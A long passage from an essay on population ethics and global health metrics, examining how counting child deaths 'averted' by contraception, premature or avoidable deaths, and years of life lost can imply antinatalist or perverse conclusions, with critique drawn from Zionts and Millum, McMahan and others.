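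His most serious answer concerns people not yet born. He wrote that being generous with one's own possessions is quite different from being generous with those of posterity, and asked whether future Indians would thank the rich countries for helping their population to double. Some might, since they would not exist if their grandparents had starved. He also held that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. On that view, feeding people is right while a country is within its carrying capacity and may be wrong beyond it.

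Evidence could therefore show that Hardin was wrong. If fertility falls and no population crash comes, letting people starve has prevented no later deaths, and by his own standard he should have supported the food aid.

A planner who minimises the plain death count has no such reason to change course. The girl saved from malaria may still have descendants, whose deaths add to the total even if no crash comes. This planner could use Roodman's estimates only to find where rescues add the fewest deaths. The planner would send bed nets to places where parents have one more child for each child they lose, which are mostly places where few children die, and would prefer to send none to Niger, where many more children die and parents replace fewer of them.

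## Family planning programmes credited with preventing child deaths

Health agencies have promoted contraception for more than thirty years, partly to reduce child deaths. Some of the reduction comes from longer gaps between births, which give babies a better chance of survival. But in two influential estimates, most of the child deaths that family planning prevents are prevented because the children are never conceived.

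The analysts who made these estimates were comparing health programmes, and counting deaths let them compare contraceptives with vaccines and midwives. They did not object to birth itself, as the Encratites did, and unlike Hardin they wanted to send more aid to poor countries. They counted mainly stillbirths and deaths before the age of five, over one year in one case and twenty-three in the other, but even over these short horizons every birth that contraception prevented lowered the estimated number of deaths.

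### From contraceptives to missing deaths

Both estimates rely on the Lives Saved Tool, free software that grew out of a 2003 series on child survival in *The Lancet*. For example, a user might raise the share of children with diarrhoea who receive rehydration salts from 40% to 99%. The software then lowers the death rate from diarrhoea, based on that increase and an estimate of how well the salts work. Death rates in the model change only when the coverage of some treatment changes.

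The Lives Saved Tool uses a companion program, FamPlan, to estimate how far contraception would reduce births. Perin, Amouzou and Walker (2017) explain in *Predicting high risk births with contraceptive prevalence and contraceptive method-mix* that fewer births then lead to fewer maternal and child deaths in the model, with no change in the death rate per birth.

Stover and Winfrey (2017), in *The effects of family planning and other factors on fertility, abortion, miscarriage*, set out the formula. FamPlan starts from the number of children women would have on average if nothing reduced their fertility. It multiplies this by five fractions, for marriage, breastfeeding and abstinence after a birth, abortion, sterility, and contraception. The fraction for contraception is

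C = 1 − 1.08 × u × e

where u is the share of married women using contraception and e is its average effectiveness. (The 1.08 allows for sterilised women who are already past the menopause.)

For Mali, Stover and Winfrey consider a rise in contraceptive use from 10% to 30% over ten years. With methods that are 95% effective, C falls from 0.90 to 0.69, and if the other fractions stay the same, births per woman fall from 6.1 to about 4.7. Because the number of women is growing, the number of children under five still rises by 8%, compared with 33% without the extra contraception. If each child's risk of dying stayed the same, roughly a fifth fewer children would die than without the extra contraception, because fewer would be born.

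*Scaling Up Family Planning to Reduce Maternal and Child Mortality*, a study of South Africa, calculates child deaths as its last step by multiplying births by the under-five death rate. If contraceptive use rises, it projects 1,064,000 births in 2030 and 17 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births, which gives 18,100 child deaths. It credits the extra contraception with averting another 4,500. At 17 deaths per 1,000 births, averting 4,500 deaths requires about 265,000 fewer births, including some 260,000 children who would have lived past five.

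Nobody can observe a pregnancy that didn't happen, so modellers have to assume how many contraceptive users would have conceived without contraception. *Harmonizing Methods for Estimating the Impact of Contraceptive Use on Unintended Pregnancy* (Askew, Weinberger and colleagues, 2017) describes how the teams behind five models compared their assumptions. Some teams had assumed that 85% of these women would become pregnant within a year, which is the rate among American women who stop using contraception in order to conceive. Others had used 40%. The teams settled on 31%, an estimate for women who do not want to conceive but use no contraception. For a model that had used 85%, this change alone cuts the estimated number of pregnancies averted by more than half.

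Many women with an *unmet need* for contraception want a child later. The usual definition includes women who want to wait at least two years, so some of the births missing from a one-year count are only postponed. A child born later will also have some risk of dying young, but that death would come after the count has ended.

### The two estimates

*Advancing social and economic development by investing in women's and children's health* (Stenberg, Axelson and colleagues, 2013) estimated what 74 countries could gain by 2035 from spending about $5 more per person each year on 50 health measures. These countries had 4.9 billion people and more than 95% of the world's maternal and child deaths. In the most ambitious scenario, average coverage of modern contraception would reach 50% instead of staying at 30%.

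Compared with keeping coverage of all 50 measures at its 2012 level, this would prevent the deaths of 147 million children and 5 million women, as well as 32 million stillbirths. In their discussion section, Stenberg and colleagues attribute 78 million of the prevented child deaths (53%) to family planning and 69 million (47%) to other health care. The results section of the version published online gives the share due to fewer births as 47%, so the two percentages may have been swapped in one place. With either percentage, about half of the 147 million child deaths would be prevented because the children would never be born.

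The total is also larger because child deaths rise in the baseline, where the population keeps growing while death rates stay constant. As a result, more child deaths are prevented in 2035 than were occurring each year when the study came out.

Family planning looks cheap on this accounting. It takes up $12.8 billion, or 4%, of the $316 billion that the study allots directly to its six packages of care. That is about $160 for each child death averted, against roughly $4,400 for each one averted by the other five packages. Neither figure includes the cost of strengthening health systems, and the packages also help women. A ministry that ranked programmes by cost per child death averted would fund contraceptives before antibiotics.

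The second estimate comes from Disease Control Priorities, a World Bank series on which health measures offer good value. Black, Levin and colleagues (2016) summarised its findings for 75 countries in *Reproductive, maternal, newborn, and child health*. They calculated that meeting 90% of the unmet need for contraception in 2015 would have reduced births that year by almost 28 million. They also calculated the effect of providing other maternal, newborn and child care to 90% of the people who needed it.

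| Deaths prevented in a year | Contraception | Other care |
|---|---|---|
| Women, from pregnancy or childbirth | 67,000 | 149,000 |
| Stillbirths | 564,000 | 849,000 |
| Babies in their first month | 440,000 | 1,498,000 |
| Older children under five | 473,000 | 1,515,000 |

Black and colleagues warn that these columns can't be added together, because both start from 2015 birth and death rates. If other care improved first, fewer of the children whose births contraception prevents would have died, so contraception would avert fewer deaths.

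The order in which contraception and better care are credited can greatly change contraception's share of the deaths prevented. Let B be the number of births and r the death rate, with subscript 0 for the present and 1 for the improved future. Total deaths fall from B₀r₀ to B₁r₁. Contraception's share of that fall is (B₀ − B₁)r₀ if it is credited before better care, but only (B₀ − B₁)r₁ if it is credited after.

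The Guttmacher Institute, an American reproductive health research organisation, separately estimates that full care for mothers and babies in developing countries would reduce newborn deaths from 2.7 million a year to 655,000, and that adding full provision of contraception would reduce them to 538,000. Contraception therefore averts 117,000 deaths a year if it is counted after care. The drop from 655,000 to 538,000 suggests that births fall by about 18%, so contraception would avert about 480,000 deaths if it were counted first, even though the same women avoid the same pregnancies in both cases.

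### Thirty survivors for each averted death

The Disease Control Priorities figures imply that 913,000 of the 28 million missing children, about 3.3%, would have died before the age of five. Most of the other 27 million would probably have lived for decades. So for each early death that contraception averts, about thirty children who would have survived past five are not born. The analysts count the averted deaths as a benefit of contraception but leave out the children who would have survived.

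Zionts and Millum base their charge of antinatalism on this omission. Each birth adds about 0.033 early deaths on average, and nothing in the lives of the children who survive can make up for them. They also cite a comparison by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which a programme that saves a one-year-old who then lives another sixty years gets the same credit as one that prevents that child from ever existing.

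Two years earlier, Oas had raised the same problem in *Lives Saved* (2019), from a very different political position. She wrote for C-Fam, a group that campaigns against abortion and opposes the international family planning movement. If one child in ten dies before the age of five, she argued, contraception has to prevent ten births to avert one death. The nine who would have survived enter the analysis only as a saving on health care. Oas thought that these missing survivors would probably outnumber the children saved by all the other programmes. Her arithmetic is sound regardless of her views on contraception, and the Disease Control Priorities figures support her conclusion, with 27 million missing survivors against 3 million newborns and older children saved by other care.

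The age limit of five keeps the number of deaths counted as prevented by fewer births fairly small. For 28 million fewer births, it is 0.9 million. By the world life table for 2026, about 17% of newborns die before they are sixty, so counting deaths up to that age would raise the number to nearly 5 million. With no age limit it would be 28 million, because everyone eventually dies, and for the same reason the survival of the 67,000 women would add nothing.

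One defence of counting the early deaths is that they also harm parents. A woman who avoids an unwanted pregnancy also avoids a small risk of burying a child, and she exists whether or not the child does. On the figures above, contraception would spare families about a million stillbirths and newborn deaths a year. This benefit is real, but it goes to parents, so an analyst who counts it should also count what surviving children mean to them. For a woman who wants a child, the hope of raising one usually outweighs a 3% risk of losing one. Counting the grief is therefore a reason to offer contraception to women who want it, but it does not justify describing the result as children saved.

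### Infertility treatment

Zionts and Millum's second objection is that if preventing a pregnancy is credited with preventing the deaths that might have followed, then a treatment that makes pregnancy possible should be blamed for such deaths.

Zionts and Millum give the example of treating sexually transmitted infections. The Guttmacher Institute estimated that $2.3 billion would cure every woman in low- and middle-income countries who has one of the four main infections. Treating chlamydia and gonorrhoea alone would prevent 3 million cases of infertility, which Guttmacher counted as a benefit. But if each of those women then had one child, the death rates implied by the Disease Control Priorities figures would result in about 98,000 deaths before the age of five and 60,000 stillbirths. An analyst who credits contraception with averting such deaths should subtract these from the value of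 the treatment. Zionts and Millum say only that the treatment might count as harmful overall, and they are right to be cautious because curing infections has other benefits.

Black and colleagues call infertility a "hidden burden". They report that 48.5 million women were involuntarily childless in 2010, and that in poor countries these women may face stigma, divorce and the loss of an inheritance. Yet helping them conceive would add to child deaths by the same review's accounting.

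A defender of the accounting could answer that contraception prevents unwanted pregnancies, while infertility treatment allows wanted ones. That is a good reason to pay for both, but it depends on what women want, not on how many children might die. Zionts and Millum make a similar point using the idea of reproductive justice, which gives the right to have children the same weight as the right not to have them. Both groups of analysts say they want to advance human rights, so this objection should trouble them.

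### When people become the health problem

Zionts and Millum trace both difficulties to the mistake of treating the number of people as a health problem in itself. Almost everyone is ill at some time, so nearly any reduction in population reduces total illness. Fewer births now also mean that fewer young adults will die on the roads or have a mental illness in twenty years, so by this reasoning contraception would count as a road safety measure.

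The total number of ill people may fall even when people become less healthy. Suppose 10% of people are ill in a country of a million and 15% are ill in a country of half a million. The larger country has 100,000 ill people and the smaller has 75,000. A health service that aimed only to reduce the total would prefer the smaller country, even though a person there is more likely to be ill.

Zionts and Millum think health services are right to want less disease, but only by tackling what makes people ill. Otherwise, the services might shift some of their attention from health to reducing the population. Zionts and Millum object that the analysts entered population ethics without noticing, and treated a decision about who will be born as one about how to care for people who will exist anyway. They do not accuse the analysts of holding the wrong theory of population ethics.

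### Stillbirths, miscarriages and embryos

The number of deaths credited to preventing a pregnancy also depends on whether deaths before birth are counted. In the Disease Control Priorities figures, adding stillbirths to deaths before the age of five raises the annual total averted by contraception from 913,000 to 1.48 million. Adding miscarriages would raise it far more. FamPlan assumes by default that 13% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, which would mean about 4.3 million miscarriages averted alongside 28 million births, excluding those among pregnancies that would otherwise have ended in abortion. The total would then be 5.7 million deaths, or 0.2 for each birth prevented, compared with 0.033 when only deaths before the age of five are counted.

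Stover and Winfrey note that miscarriage rates vary widely depending on whether researchers count from conception, four weeks or eight weeks. Counting from conception includes embryos that die before the woman knows she is pregnant. If, for illustration, one such embryo died for every child born, preventing 28 million births would avert another 28 million deaths.

Including miscarriages also changes where preventing births gets the most credit. Stover and Winfrey's figures give about 17 miscarriages per 100 births in Mali and 24 in Ukraine. The model applies the same miscarriage rate everywhere, but Ukraine's figure is higher because more pregnancies there end in abortion, so there are more pregnancies for each birth. Preventing births in a country with good hospitals gets almost no credit if only early childhood deaths count, but it gets a great deal of credit in every country if miscarriages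 count too.

Neither group of analysts counts miscarriages. There may be good reasons to include stillbirths but not miscarriages, but they must come from a view about when a death matters, because the same arithmetic applies at every stage. Someone who regarded each embryo as a person and cared only about minimising deaths would have an even stronger reason than these analysts to prevent conception. Oas avoids this conclusion because she holds that saving a life requires "a living survivor".

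### Labels and headlines

Stenberg and colleagues reported the two kinds of benefit separately. They used "lives saved" for the effect of health care on children who are born, and "deaths averted" for the effect of having fewer births. But in the abstract they add the two figures together and promise to prevent the "needless deaths of 147 million children".

Later accounts often dropped the distinction. PMNCH, the partnership that helped to coordinate the study, gives only the total in the overview of its *Knowledge Summary #28 New Global Investment Framework for Women's and Children's Health*. The Population Reference Bureau (2014) reported that the extra spending "can save 147 million children". Diep's *How Birth Control Could Save Lives*, in *Pacific Standard*, described the 440,000 newborn deaths in the other estimate as infants whose lives contraception would save. Starbird, Norton and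 Marcus (2016) kept the word "avert" in *Investing in Family Planning*, but used the 78 million deaths and the 4% of costs to argue for funding.

According to Oas, in 2014 the US Agency for International Development placed a third of the children's lives it expected to save by 2020 in a category labelled "child lives saved from demographic impact".

In most uses of the Lives Saved Tool, describing deaths avoided as "lives saved" is harmless. *Impact of IYCF practices, as measured by national nutrition surveys* (2025), which examines infant feeding in Burkina Faso, treats the two numbers as the same. They are the same in this case because better feeding does not prevent the child from being born. The numbers differ only when a programme also changes the number of births.

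Some modellers doubted the figures before Zionts and Millum wrote. Askew and colleagues, who included developers of the main models, called the estimates of newborn, infant and child deaths averted the "weakest elements" of all these models. Family Planning 2020, an international initiative to bring modern contraception to 120 million more women, left these estimates out of its indicators but kept those for unintended pregnancies, unsafe abortions and maternal deaths.

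The modellers worried more about evidence than ethics. They knew that babies born very soon after a sibling die more often, but were less sure that the short gap was the cause, especially for deaths after the first birthday. They could not settle on a common method, so they agreed that each model's description should specify whether it counts deaths prevented by lower risks or by fewer births. Marie Stopes International's model counts those prevented by lower risks and Guttmacher's counts those prevented by fewer births, and Askew and colleagues warn that the results differ in order of magnitude. Estimates based on fewer births need much less evidence about what makes children die, since preventing enough births is bound to prevent some deaths, but they don't measure any benefit to children.

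### Two conditions for counting these deaths

Zionts and Millum would allow analysts to count deaths averted by non-existence only if they fully account for how a programme changes who is born and how many, including people who do not die young. Analysts would also have to justify the weight they give to possible people compared with existing ones. In their view, analysts who cannot do both should count only the lives of existing people that the programme saves.

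If an analyst counts each early death as a loss of 1 and each longer life as a gain of v, preventing 28 million births a year removes 0.9 million losses and 27 million gains. Contraception then counts as harmful if v is greater than about 1/30. If v is 1, meaning a longer life is as good as an early death is bad, the net harm equals that of about 26 million early deaths a year.

Most people who reject the antinatalist result will not accept this one either. Every birth counts as bad if an account leaves out the survivors, but every avoided birth counts as a serious loss if the account includes them at close to full value. The second condition is essential because the answer depends almost entirely on the weight given to people who may never exist. Zionts and Millum do not choose a weight. They mention Greaves's proposal to value whole outcomes as one way forward and leave the question to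 later research.

Until someone answers it, leaving these deaths out seems better. Doing so avoids both results, and the figures for contraception would then include only benefits that hardly anyone disputes.

### The case for contraception without them

The clearest of these benefits is that fewer women die. The 67,000 maternal deaths in the Disease Control Priorities estimate are deaths of women who already exist, so preventing them saves lives in the ordinary sense. Black and colleagues add that about half of unwanted pregnancies end in abortion, and unsafe abortions cause complications for about 8.5 million women a year. Oas objects that contraception does nothing for women who want children and face a dangerous birth, which is true and is a reason to fund midwives as well as contraception.

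Contraception can also reduce child deaths by changing the timing of births. A couple who wait two years will have a different child from the one they would have had sooner. But the benefit doesn't depend on having fewer people, because the number of children can stay the same while fewer of them die.

The benefit from spacing is probably modest. Perin and colleagues compared 207 surveys from 71 countries and at first found no link between contraceptive use and the share of births that came within eighteen months of the previous one. Couples who plan to be sterilised may have their children close together beforehand, which would hide the effect of other methods. Once the researchers adjusted for the methods used and for differences between countries, a ten-point rise in use was associated with a fall of about a tenth in that share. These closely spaced births make up 6% of all births, so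 the change is around half a percentage point. Higher use was also associated with a smaller share of fifth and later births but a larger share of first births, both of which carry extra risk.

Smaller families may also be better off. Stenberg and colleagues estimate that lower fertility would add about 1% to the combined national income of the 74 countries by 2035, and more than 8% in 27 of them, partly because each worker would have fewer dependants. These gains would go to people who exist, though the estimates rest on many economic assumptions.

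Askew and colleagues describe the primary purpose of family planning as enabling women to protect themselves against unintended pregnancy. This purpose applies as much to a woman in Norway who does not want a child as to one in Niger, although preventing a birth in Norway averts almost no child deaths.

This purpose also rules out some programmes that would score well on a count of averted deaths. A forced sterilisation prevents as many births as one the woman asked for. Oas cites a Guttmacher analysis in which lack of access explained only about 5% of unmet need, while far more women mentioned side effects, infrequent sex or personal opposition. Stenberg and colleagues assume that contraceptive use will rise to 50%, so a government working towards their projection might have to persuade women who have reasons to refuse, and a target for deaths averted would give it no reason to avoid coercion.

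Zionts and Millum suggest two measures that avoid counting missing children. The first, *couple-years of protection*, converts the contraceptives supplied into the length of time they protect a couple from pregnancy. It is easy to calculate, but it would count a forced sterilisation as many years of success. The second builds on Leigh Senderowicz's work on *contraceptive autonomy*, which is people's ability to decide freely about contraception and act on their decisions. It is harder to measure, but it would not count a woman's free refusal of contraception as a failure.

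## Counting only premature or avoidable deaths

Few people see a death at ninety as the same kind of failure as a death at five. The ninety-year-old has had a long life and would soon have died of something else, whereas the child might have lived another eighty years, and a vaccine or a cheap drug would often have prevented the death. An obvious fix is therefore to minimise only deaths before old age, or only deaths that someone could have postponed, instead of all deaths.

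Much of health policy already counts only premature or avoidable deaths. Solberg and Gamlund point out in *How Should We Evaluate Deaths?* that a plain count gives the same weight to each of the 56.4 million deaths in 2015, although 5.9 million were of children under five and most were of older adults.

Counting only premature deaths also gives a planner a target that medicine can reach. Jamison, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Global health 2050*, quote the epidemiologist Richard Doll: "In old age death is inevitable, but death before old age is not." If everyone lived to seventy, no death would be premature however many people were born, so a planner who minimised premature deaths would have no reason to prevent births.

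### Three working definitions

The Lancet Commission on Investing in Health wants countries to halve the chance of premature death between 2019 and 2050. Its third report, *Global health 2050*, defines a premature death as one before the age of 70. *Halving premature death and improving quality of life at all ages* (Norheim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study for the commission, calculates the chance that a newborn would die before 70 if the death rates in the year of birth lasted for the child's whole life. Worldwide, this chance fell from 56% in 1970 to 31% in 2019, and 34 countries had halved it in 31 years or less.

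Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use a second definition, based on cause as well as age. They count deaths under 75 from listed diseases and injuries, and call a death *preventable* if public health measures could have avoided it and *treatable* if good medical care could have. Eurostat (2026) estimates that there were about 1.0 million such deaths in the EU in 2023. Of these, 655,321 were preventable, with lung cancer the largest cause, and 376,434 were treatable. Ischaemic heart disease is on both lists, so Eurostat splits its deaths equally between them. The OECD counts more than 3 million avoidable deaths across 36 countries in the same year.

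The third approach weights every death by *years of life lost*, the gap between the person's age at death and a reference lifespan. If the reference is 90, a death at five counts as 85 years and a death at 88 as two. The measure is best known from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much harm each disease does worldwide.

The Lancet Commission's target is a probability of premature death, which does not fall just because fewer people are born. Eurostat and the OECD instead add up deaths in their headline totals, and a planner who tried to minimise such a total over a long horizon would have a reason to prevent births.

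### A lower cost per birth

If only premature or avoidable deaths count, each birth raises the expected number of counted deaths by the chance that the newborn will die such a death. With no limit on the horizon, this increase is smaller than the one death each birth adds when all deaths count.

| Deaths counted | Cost per birth |
|---|---|
| All deaths | 1 |
| Before 70, Nigeria | 0.63 |
| Before 70, world | 0.31 |
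| Before 70, United States | 0.22 |
| Avoidable and before 75, EU | roughly 0.18 |
| Before 70, western Europe and Canada | 0.15 |
| Before 70, Japan | 0.12 |

The figures for deaths before 70 are the 2019 estimates of Norheim and colleagues. The figure for avoidable deaths is a rough conversion from Eurostat's rate of 237.7 deaths per 100,000 people under 75, which would add up to about 0.18 deaths per person over 75 years. The same conversion gives about 0.11 for Cyprus, the lowest in the EU, and around a third for Latvia, the highest.

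These are large reductions, but the penalty on a birth reaches zero only when nobody has any chance of dying prematurely. Among the 30 most populous countries, South Korea reduced its risk of premature death fastest between 2010 and 2019, by 3.9% a year. At that rate, its risk would fall from 12% to below 1% in a little over sixty years, and Korean births would still carry a small penalty. Under any objective that penalises some deaths and gives no credit for being alive, no birth can score above zero in itself.

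Counting only premature deaths also makes birthplace matter over a full lifetime, whereas counting all deaths does not. A planner who counts only deaths before 70 would rather prevent one birth in Nigeria than five in Japan.

### Twenty-seven billion births

A smaller cost per birth takes longer to outweigh the cost of killing everyone. Suppose that each newborn has a 30% chance of dying before 70, which is close to the world figure. Killing everyone alive would cause at most 8.23 billion premature deaths, using the UN's population for 2025. Future births would add more than that once their number passed

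8.23 billion ÷ 0.30 = 27.4 billion.

At today's 132 million births a year, this would take about 208 years, and the last of the premature deaths could come up to seventy years after that. If the risk were 15%, it would take 55 billion births, or about 416 years. If every death is counted, it takes only about eighty years for carrying on to involve more deaths than killing everyone.

The threshold is lower than 27 billion births, because killing people over seventy adds no premature deaths, and some of the younger people alive today will die before seventy anyway. If a quarter of the living would die early in any case, killing everyone would add about 6.2 billion premature deaths instead of 8.2 billion, and 21 billion births, or about 156 years' worth, would be enough to outweigh them.

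All this assumes, pessimistically, that the risk of premature death stays the same for centuries. Norheim and colleagues found that it fell by 1.3% a year worldwide between 2010 and 2019. If it kept falling at that rate for ever, each year's births would add fewer premature deaths than the last, and the total from all future births would approach about 3 billion (132 million × 0.30 ÷ 0.013). Adding 2 billion early deaths among people already alive brings the total to about 5 billion, so killing everyone would never reduce the number of premature deaths. A falling risk makes no such difference when all deaths are counted, so counting only premature deaths is a real improvement.

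But the risk would have to keep falling towards zero. In the United States it rose slightly over the same decade, and wars and epidemics have raised it elsewhere. Jamison and colleagues estimate that future pandemics will kill an average of about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.019 per birth at today's birth rate, although many of the victims would be over seventy. If the world risk levelled off at 1%, future births would eventually add enough premature deaths to make killing everyone score better, but only after more than two thousand years.

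### Caring for the last generation

By this count, sterilising everyone and then looking after them would be a better plan than killing them, even over a very long horizon. No one would be born later to die early, and good care would help more of the living reach seventy. If a quarter of them still died before seventy, the total would be about 2.1 billion premature deaths, compared with 8.2 billion if the planner killed everyone. Carrying on as usual would add 0.3 premature deaths per birth to the 2.1 billion. The repair therefore gives the planner a reason to let people live out their lives, which counting all deaths did not.

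A world without children would eventually run short of doctors, nurses and carers. Jamison and colleagues list falling fertility among the pressures on health services, because it leaves relatively fewer people of working age to provide care and pay for it. A planner who counts only premature deaths would have to consider this shortage for about seventy years, until the youngest people turned seventy and no later death would count as premature. The count would therefore leave out the worst of the shortage, when the youngest people left to provide care would be in their eighties.

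The harm from the shortage is also limited, because it cannot cause more early deaths than there are people alive. Suppose it raised the number of early deaths in the last generation from 2.1 to 4.1 billion. If the risk of dying early stayed at 30%, about 52 years of births would add the same 2 billion early deaths. Any planner who looked further ahead than that would still choose sterility.

Allowing births can lead to fewer premature deaths than preventing them if the risk of premature death falls quickly. If the risk fell by 2.2% a year for ever, the pace that would halve it by 2050, all future births would add only 1.8 billion premature deaths. A planner who expected a childless world to suffer 2.1 billion extra premature deaths would then let people have children. However, the planner would value those children only as future nurses, and would return to sterilisation if machines could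 do enough of the nursing.

### The seventieth birthday

A planner who counts only deaths before seventy has no reason to help anyone past that age. A treatment that gives a 71-year-old woman twenty healthy years leaves the count unchanged, but one that keeps a man alive from the day before his seventieth birthday to the day after lowers it by one. The planner also gains nothing by saving a five-year-old who then dies at 68, because she dies before seventy either way. Killing everyone over seventy would not raise the count, and might even lower it if it freed hospital beds for younger patients.

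Jamison and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of seventy is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because world life expectancy is a little over seventy, and they treat the risk of dying before that age as a proxy for illness and for survival at later ages. The proxy is reasonable as long as hospitals treat patients of 71 much as they treat patients of 69, but an agency trying to minimise premature deaths would have an incentive to treat them differently.

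Raising the age limit would protect more people, but each birth would then add more expected deaths to the count. On the 2026 world life table, moving the limit from 70 to 90 would raise that number from 0.29 to 0.82 per birth. The limit has tended to rise over time. *Avoidable Mortality* (Castelli and Nizalova, 2011), a history of the idea, describes a European atlas that counted deaths from most causes only up to age 64, and a later study that raised the limit to 75. There may be pressure to raise it again, since Jamison and colleagues report that half of all deaths in 2019 occurred after age 76, and that this age may rise to 82 by 2050.

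### Cures that raise the count

Limiting the count to avoidable deaths causes a different problem. Whether a death is avoidable depends on what medicine can do, so medical progress can increase the number of deaths that count.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people under 75 each year and nobody can prevent or treat it, so none of these deaths counts as avoidable. Researchers then find a cure, and health services get it to 60% of patients. This saves 60,000 people a year, but the other 40,000 deaths are now treatable, so avoidable deaths rise from zero to 40,000. Each birth also adds more expected avoidable deaths, because a newborn now has some chance of dying of a curable disease. A planner who minimised avoidable deaths would have a reason to stop the research, and losing all medicine would reduce treatable deaths to zero.

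Lists of avoidable causes change. The American physician David Rutstein and his colleagues drew up the first influential one in 1976, naming 91 conditions that should not kill anyone who receives timely and effective care. They revised it in 1977 and 1980 as medicine advanced, and others have since drawn up very different lists. Castelli and Nizalova describe a comparison by French and Jones, who applied two of these lists to deaths in Great Britain between 1981 and 1998. On the shorter list, 3% of deaths were avoidable. On the longer one, which included lung cancer and road accidents, 22% were. A planner could therefore cut the number of avoidable deaths expected from each birth to about a seventh by switching from the longer list to the shorter one.

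When comparing with the past, we can fix this by applying the same list to every year. If the disease counts as avoidable throughout, avoidable deaths from it fall from 100,000 to 40,000, as they should. Choosing a list is harder for a planner looking centuries ahead, because today's list leaves out deaths that later doctors could easily prevent. Counting every death that some future treatment might postpone would include these, but almost any death might qualify, so the objective would move closer to the plain count.

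A group of Australian researchers tried to avoid using lists. For each age and sex, they took the lowest death rate in any country as the unavoidable level and treated all deaths above it as avoidable. If Japan had the lowest rate for some group and improved further, avoidable deaths would rise in every other country even though no one there was worse off. The total would fall to zero if every country had the same death rates, even very high ones. Births would then add no avoidable deaths, but a planner could equalise the rates by making the healthiest countries as unhealthy as the rest.

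The measures are still helpful as a general "starting point" for judging health systems, which is how the OECD describes its figures. A country like Latvia, with three times as many avoidable deaths per head as Cyprus, probably has something to fix. The problems come from minimising the total, especially over a long period.

### Weighing deaths by what they take away

Counting years of life lost avoids the sharp cut-off at seventy, because a death at 71 counts for only two years less than one at 69. But the advice about births barely changes. World life expectancy is about 73, so with a reference lifespan of 90, each birth adds at least 17 lost years on average. On the crude assumption that everyone now alive has about 48 years left, killing them all would add roughly 395 billion lost years. If lifespans stayed the same, future births would add as many after about 176 years, or 23 billion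 births.

A measure with a fixed reference lifespan also counts people as losing years they could never have had. If a woman with an untreatable heart condition dies at sixty, the measure may count thirty lost years. It may seem fairer to compare each death with the life the person would otherwise have had. The philosopher Jeff McMahan defended a version of this view in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988). One of his examples is Joe, who is killed by a bus at 29 and turns out to have had a disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan argues that Joe lost relatively little by being hit by the bus, though he allows that Joe's mother would find no comfort in this.

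Comparisons of this kind can help to explain why a death is bad, but they make a bad target. Suppose a five-year-old girl will die tonight unless a nurse treats her. If treated, she will die at 25 of an unrelated illness, without which she would have lived to 75. Dying tonight would take only twenty years from her, since she would otherwise die at 25, whereas dying at 25 would take fifty. A planner who wants deaths to take as few years as possible should therefore tell the nurse to let her die.

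With a fixed reference lifespan of 90, a death at five counts as 85 lost years and a death at 25 as 65, so the planner would save her. That measure avoids this mistake, but it still favours her never having been born, since she would then have lost no years.

### Comparing whole lives

The natural reply is that the nurse should compare the girl's two possible lives instead of her two possible deaths. Twenty-five years of life are better than five if the extra years are worth living, even though the later death takes more from her.

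McMahan gave this reply to a similar puzzle. He thought that dying at 35 is normally worse for a person than dying at one month, for reasons to do with an infant's mind. He then imagined a baby who will die at one month if untreated and will inevitably die at 35 if treated. Most people would treat the baby, even though this leads to the worse death. McMahan concluded that "it can be better to suffer a worse death", because a death that is worse for someone when it happens may still be part of a better life.

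Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, discusses a simpler example by the philosopher Ben Bradley. A doctor cures a patient of a deadly disease, and the patient lives for ten years before dying of something else, which deprives him of another ten. He cannot complain that the doctor deprived him of the second ten years, since he would not have had them without the cure. Bradley concludes that preventing a great harm is not always important, and Millum agrees. Preventing the harm may not matter if the person has no chance of getting what it would take away.

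This also means that "prevent births" doesn't follow from "early death is bad". If a couple decides against having a child who would have died at forty, they prevent the loss of perhaps forty more years, but nobody gains those years. Millum cites a later passage in which McMahan accepts that giving someone no life at all is the wrong way to spare them an early death. Killing everyone today gives nobody extra years either, and it makes people's lives shorter than they would have been.

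The reply is convincing, but a planner who accepts it is valuing what a life contains instead of minimising deaths or losses. The reply also leaves open how much a new life is worth.

McMahan argued that coming into existence can be good for a person. If it could harm people but never benefit them, every decision to have a child would carry some risk of harm and no chance of benefit, so there would always be a moral presumption against having children. McMahan thought it clear that no such presumption exists. An objective that penalises deaths and gives no credit for lives has the asymmetry he rejected. Antinatalists such as Benatar accept a similar asymmetry and its consequences, so they would say that McMahan assumed the point in dispute.

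### Does it matter how old the person is?

Judging each death by the years it takes away makes the earliest deaths the worst. According to McMahan's *Foreword* to a collection of essays on the harm of death, the Global Burden of Disease study at first discounted later years and weighted ages differently, so an adolescent's death could count for more than a newborn's. When its researchers later dropped both adjustments, a newborn's death became the worst of all, though the death of a fetus just before birth counted for nothing.

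McMahan finds both results hard to believe. On his account, a death is worse the more good things it takes away, and the more closely the person who dies is connected, through memories, plans, beliefs and character, to the person who would have enjoyed them. A newborn has a long future to lose but almost no mental connection to it. The badness of death therefore rises during childhood, peaks between childhood and early adulthood, and then declines as there is less life left to lose. Philosophers call accounts with this rise and fall *gradualist*. Millum thinks most of the relevant mental abilities are present by age five, when a child has lasting memories and understands that there is a future.

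Gradualism can greatly reduce the number of deaths counted per birth over short horizons. If first-year deaths had no weight at all, which is more extreme than McMahan's view, the count over five years would fall from 0.035 to 0.009 on the 2026 life table. Estimates of the child deaths prevented by contraception would shrink accordingly. But the count of deaths before seventy would fall only from 0.29 to about 0.26, because most premature deaths happen to adults.

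The difference is much greater for anyone who believes that people begin to exist at conception. According to McMahan, at least two of every three human embryos and fetuses die naturally before birth. With a reference lifespan of 90, the two losses that accompany each birth would add 180 lost years, about ten times the loss expected after birth, and trying for a baby would look disastrous. A gradualist gives these early deaths little or no weight. Millum thinks public spending fits gradualism better, since governments spend far less on preventing miscarriages than they would if they regarded each one as the loss of a whole human life.

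None of this makes a birth score above zero, as long as no death has a negative weight. A gradualist also can't dismiss the deaths of future people on the grounds that they have no mental connection to their futures yet. Millum rejects a similar move in answering an objection by the philosopher John Broome, who imagined a doctor who can treat either a newborn or a young adult, each with a disease that will kill in thirty years. The adult has more interest in the future today, but in thirty years the former newborn will have more to lose, so the doctor seems to have reason to favour the adult now and the newborn later. Millum answers that the doctor should judge each death by the person's state when it happens. He adds that planting a bomb in a kindergarten is just as bad if it will go off in six years and kill children who have not been born yet. By the same reasoning, if a child born next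 year dies at thirty, that death has the full weight of an adult's.

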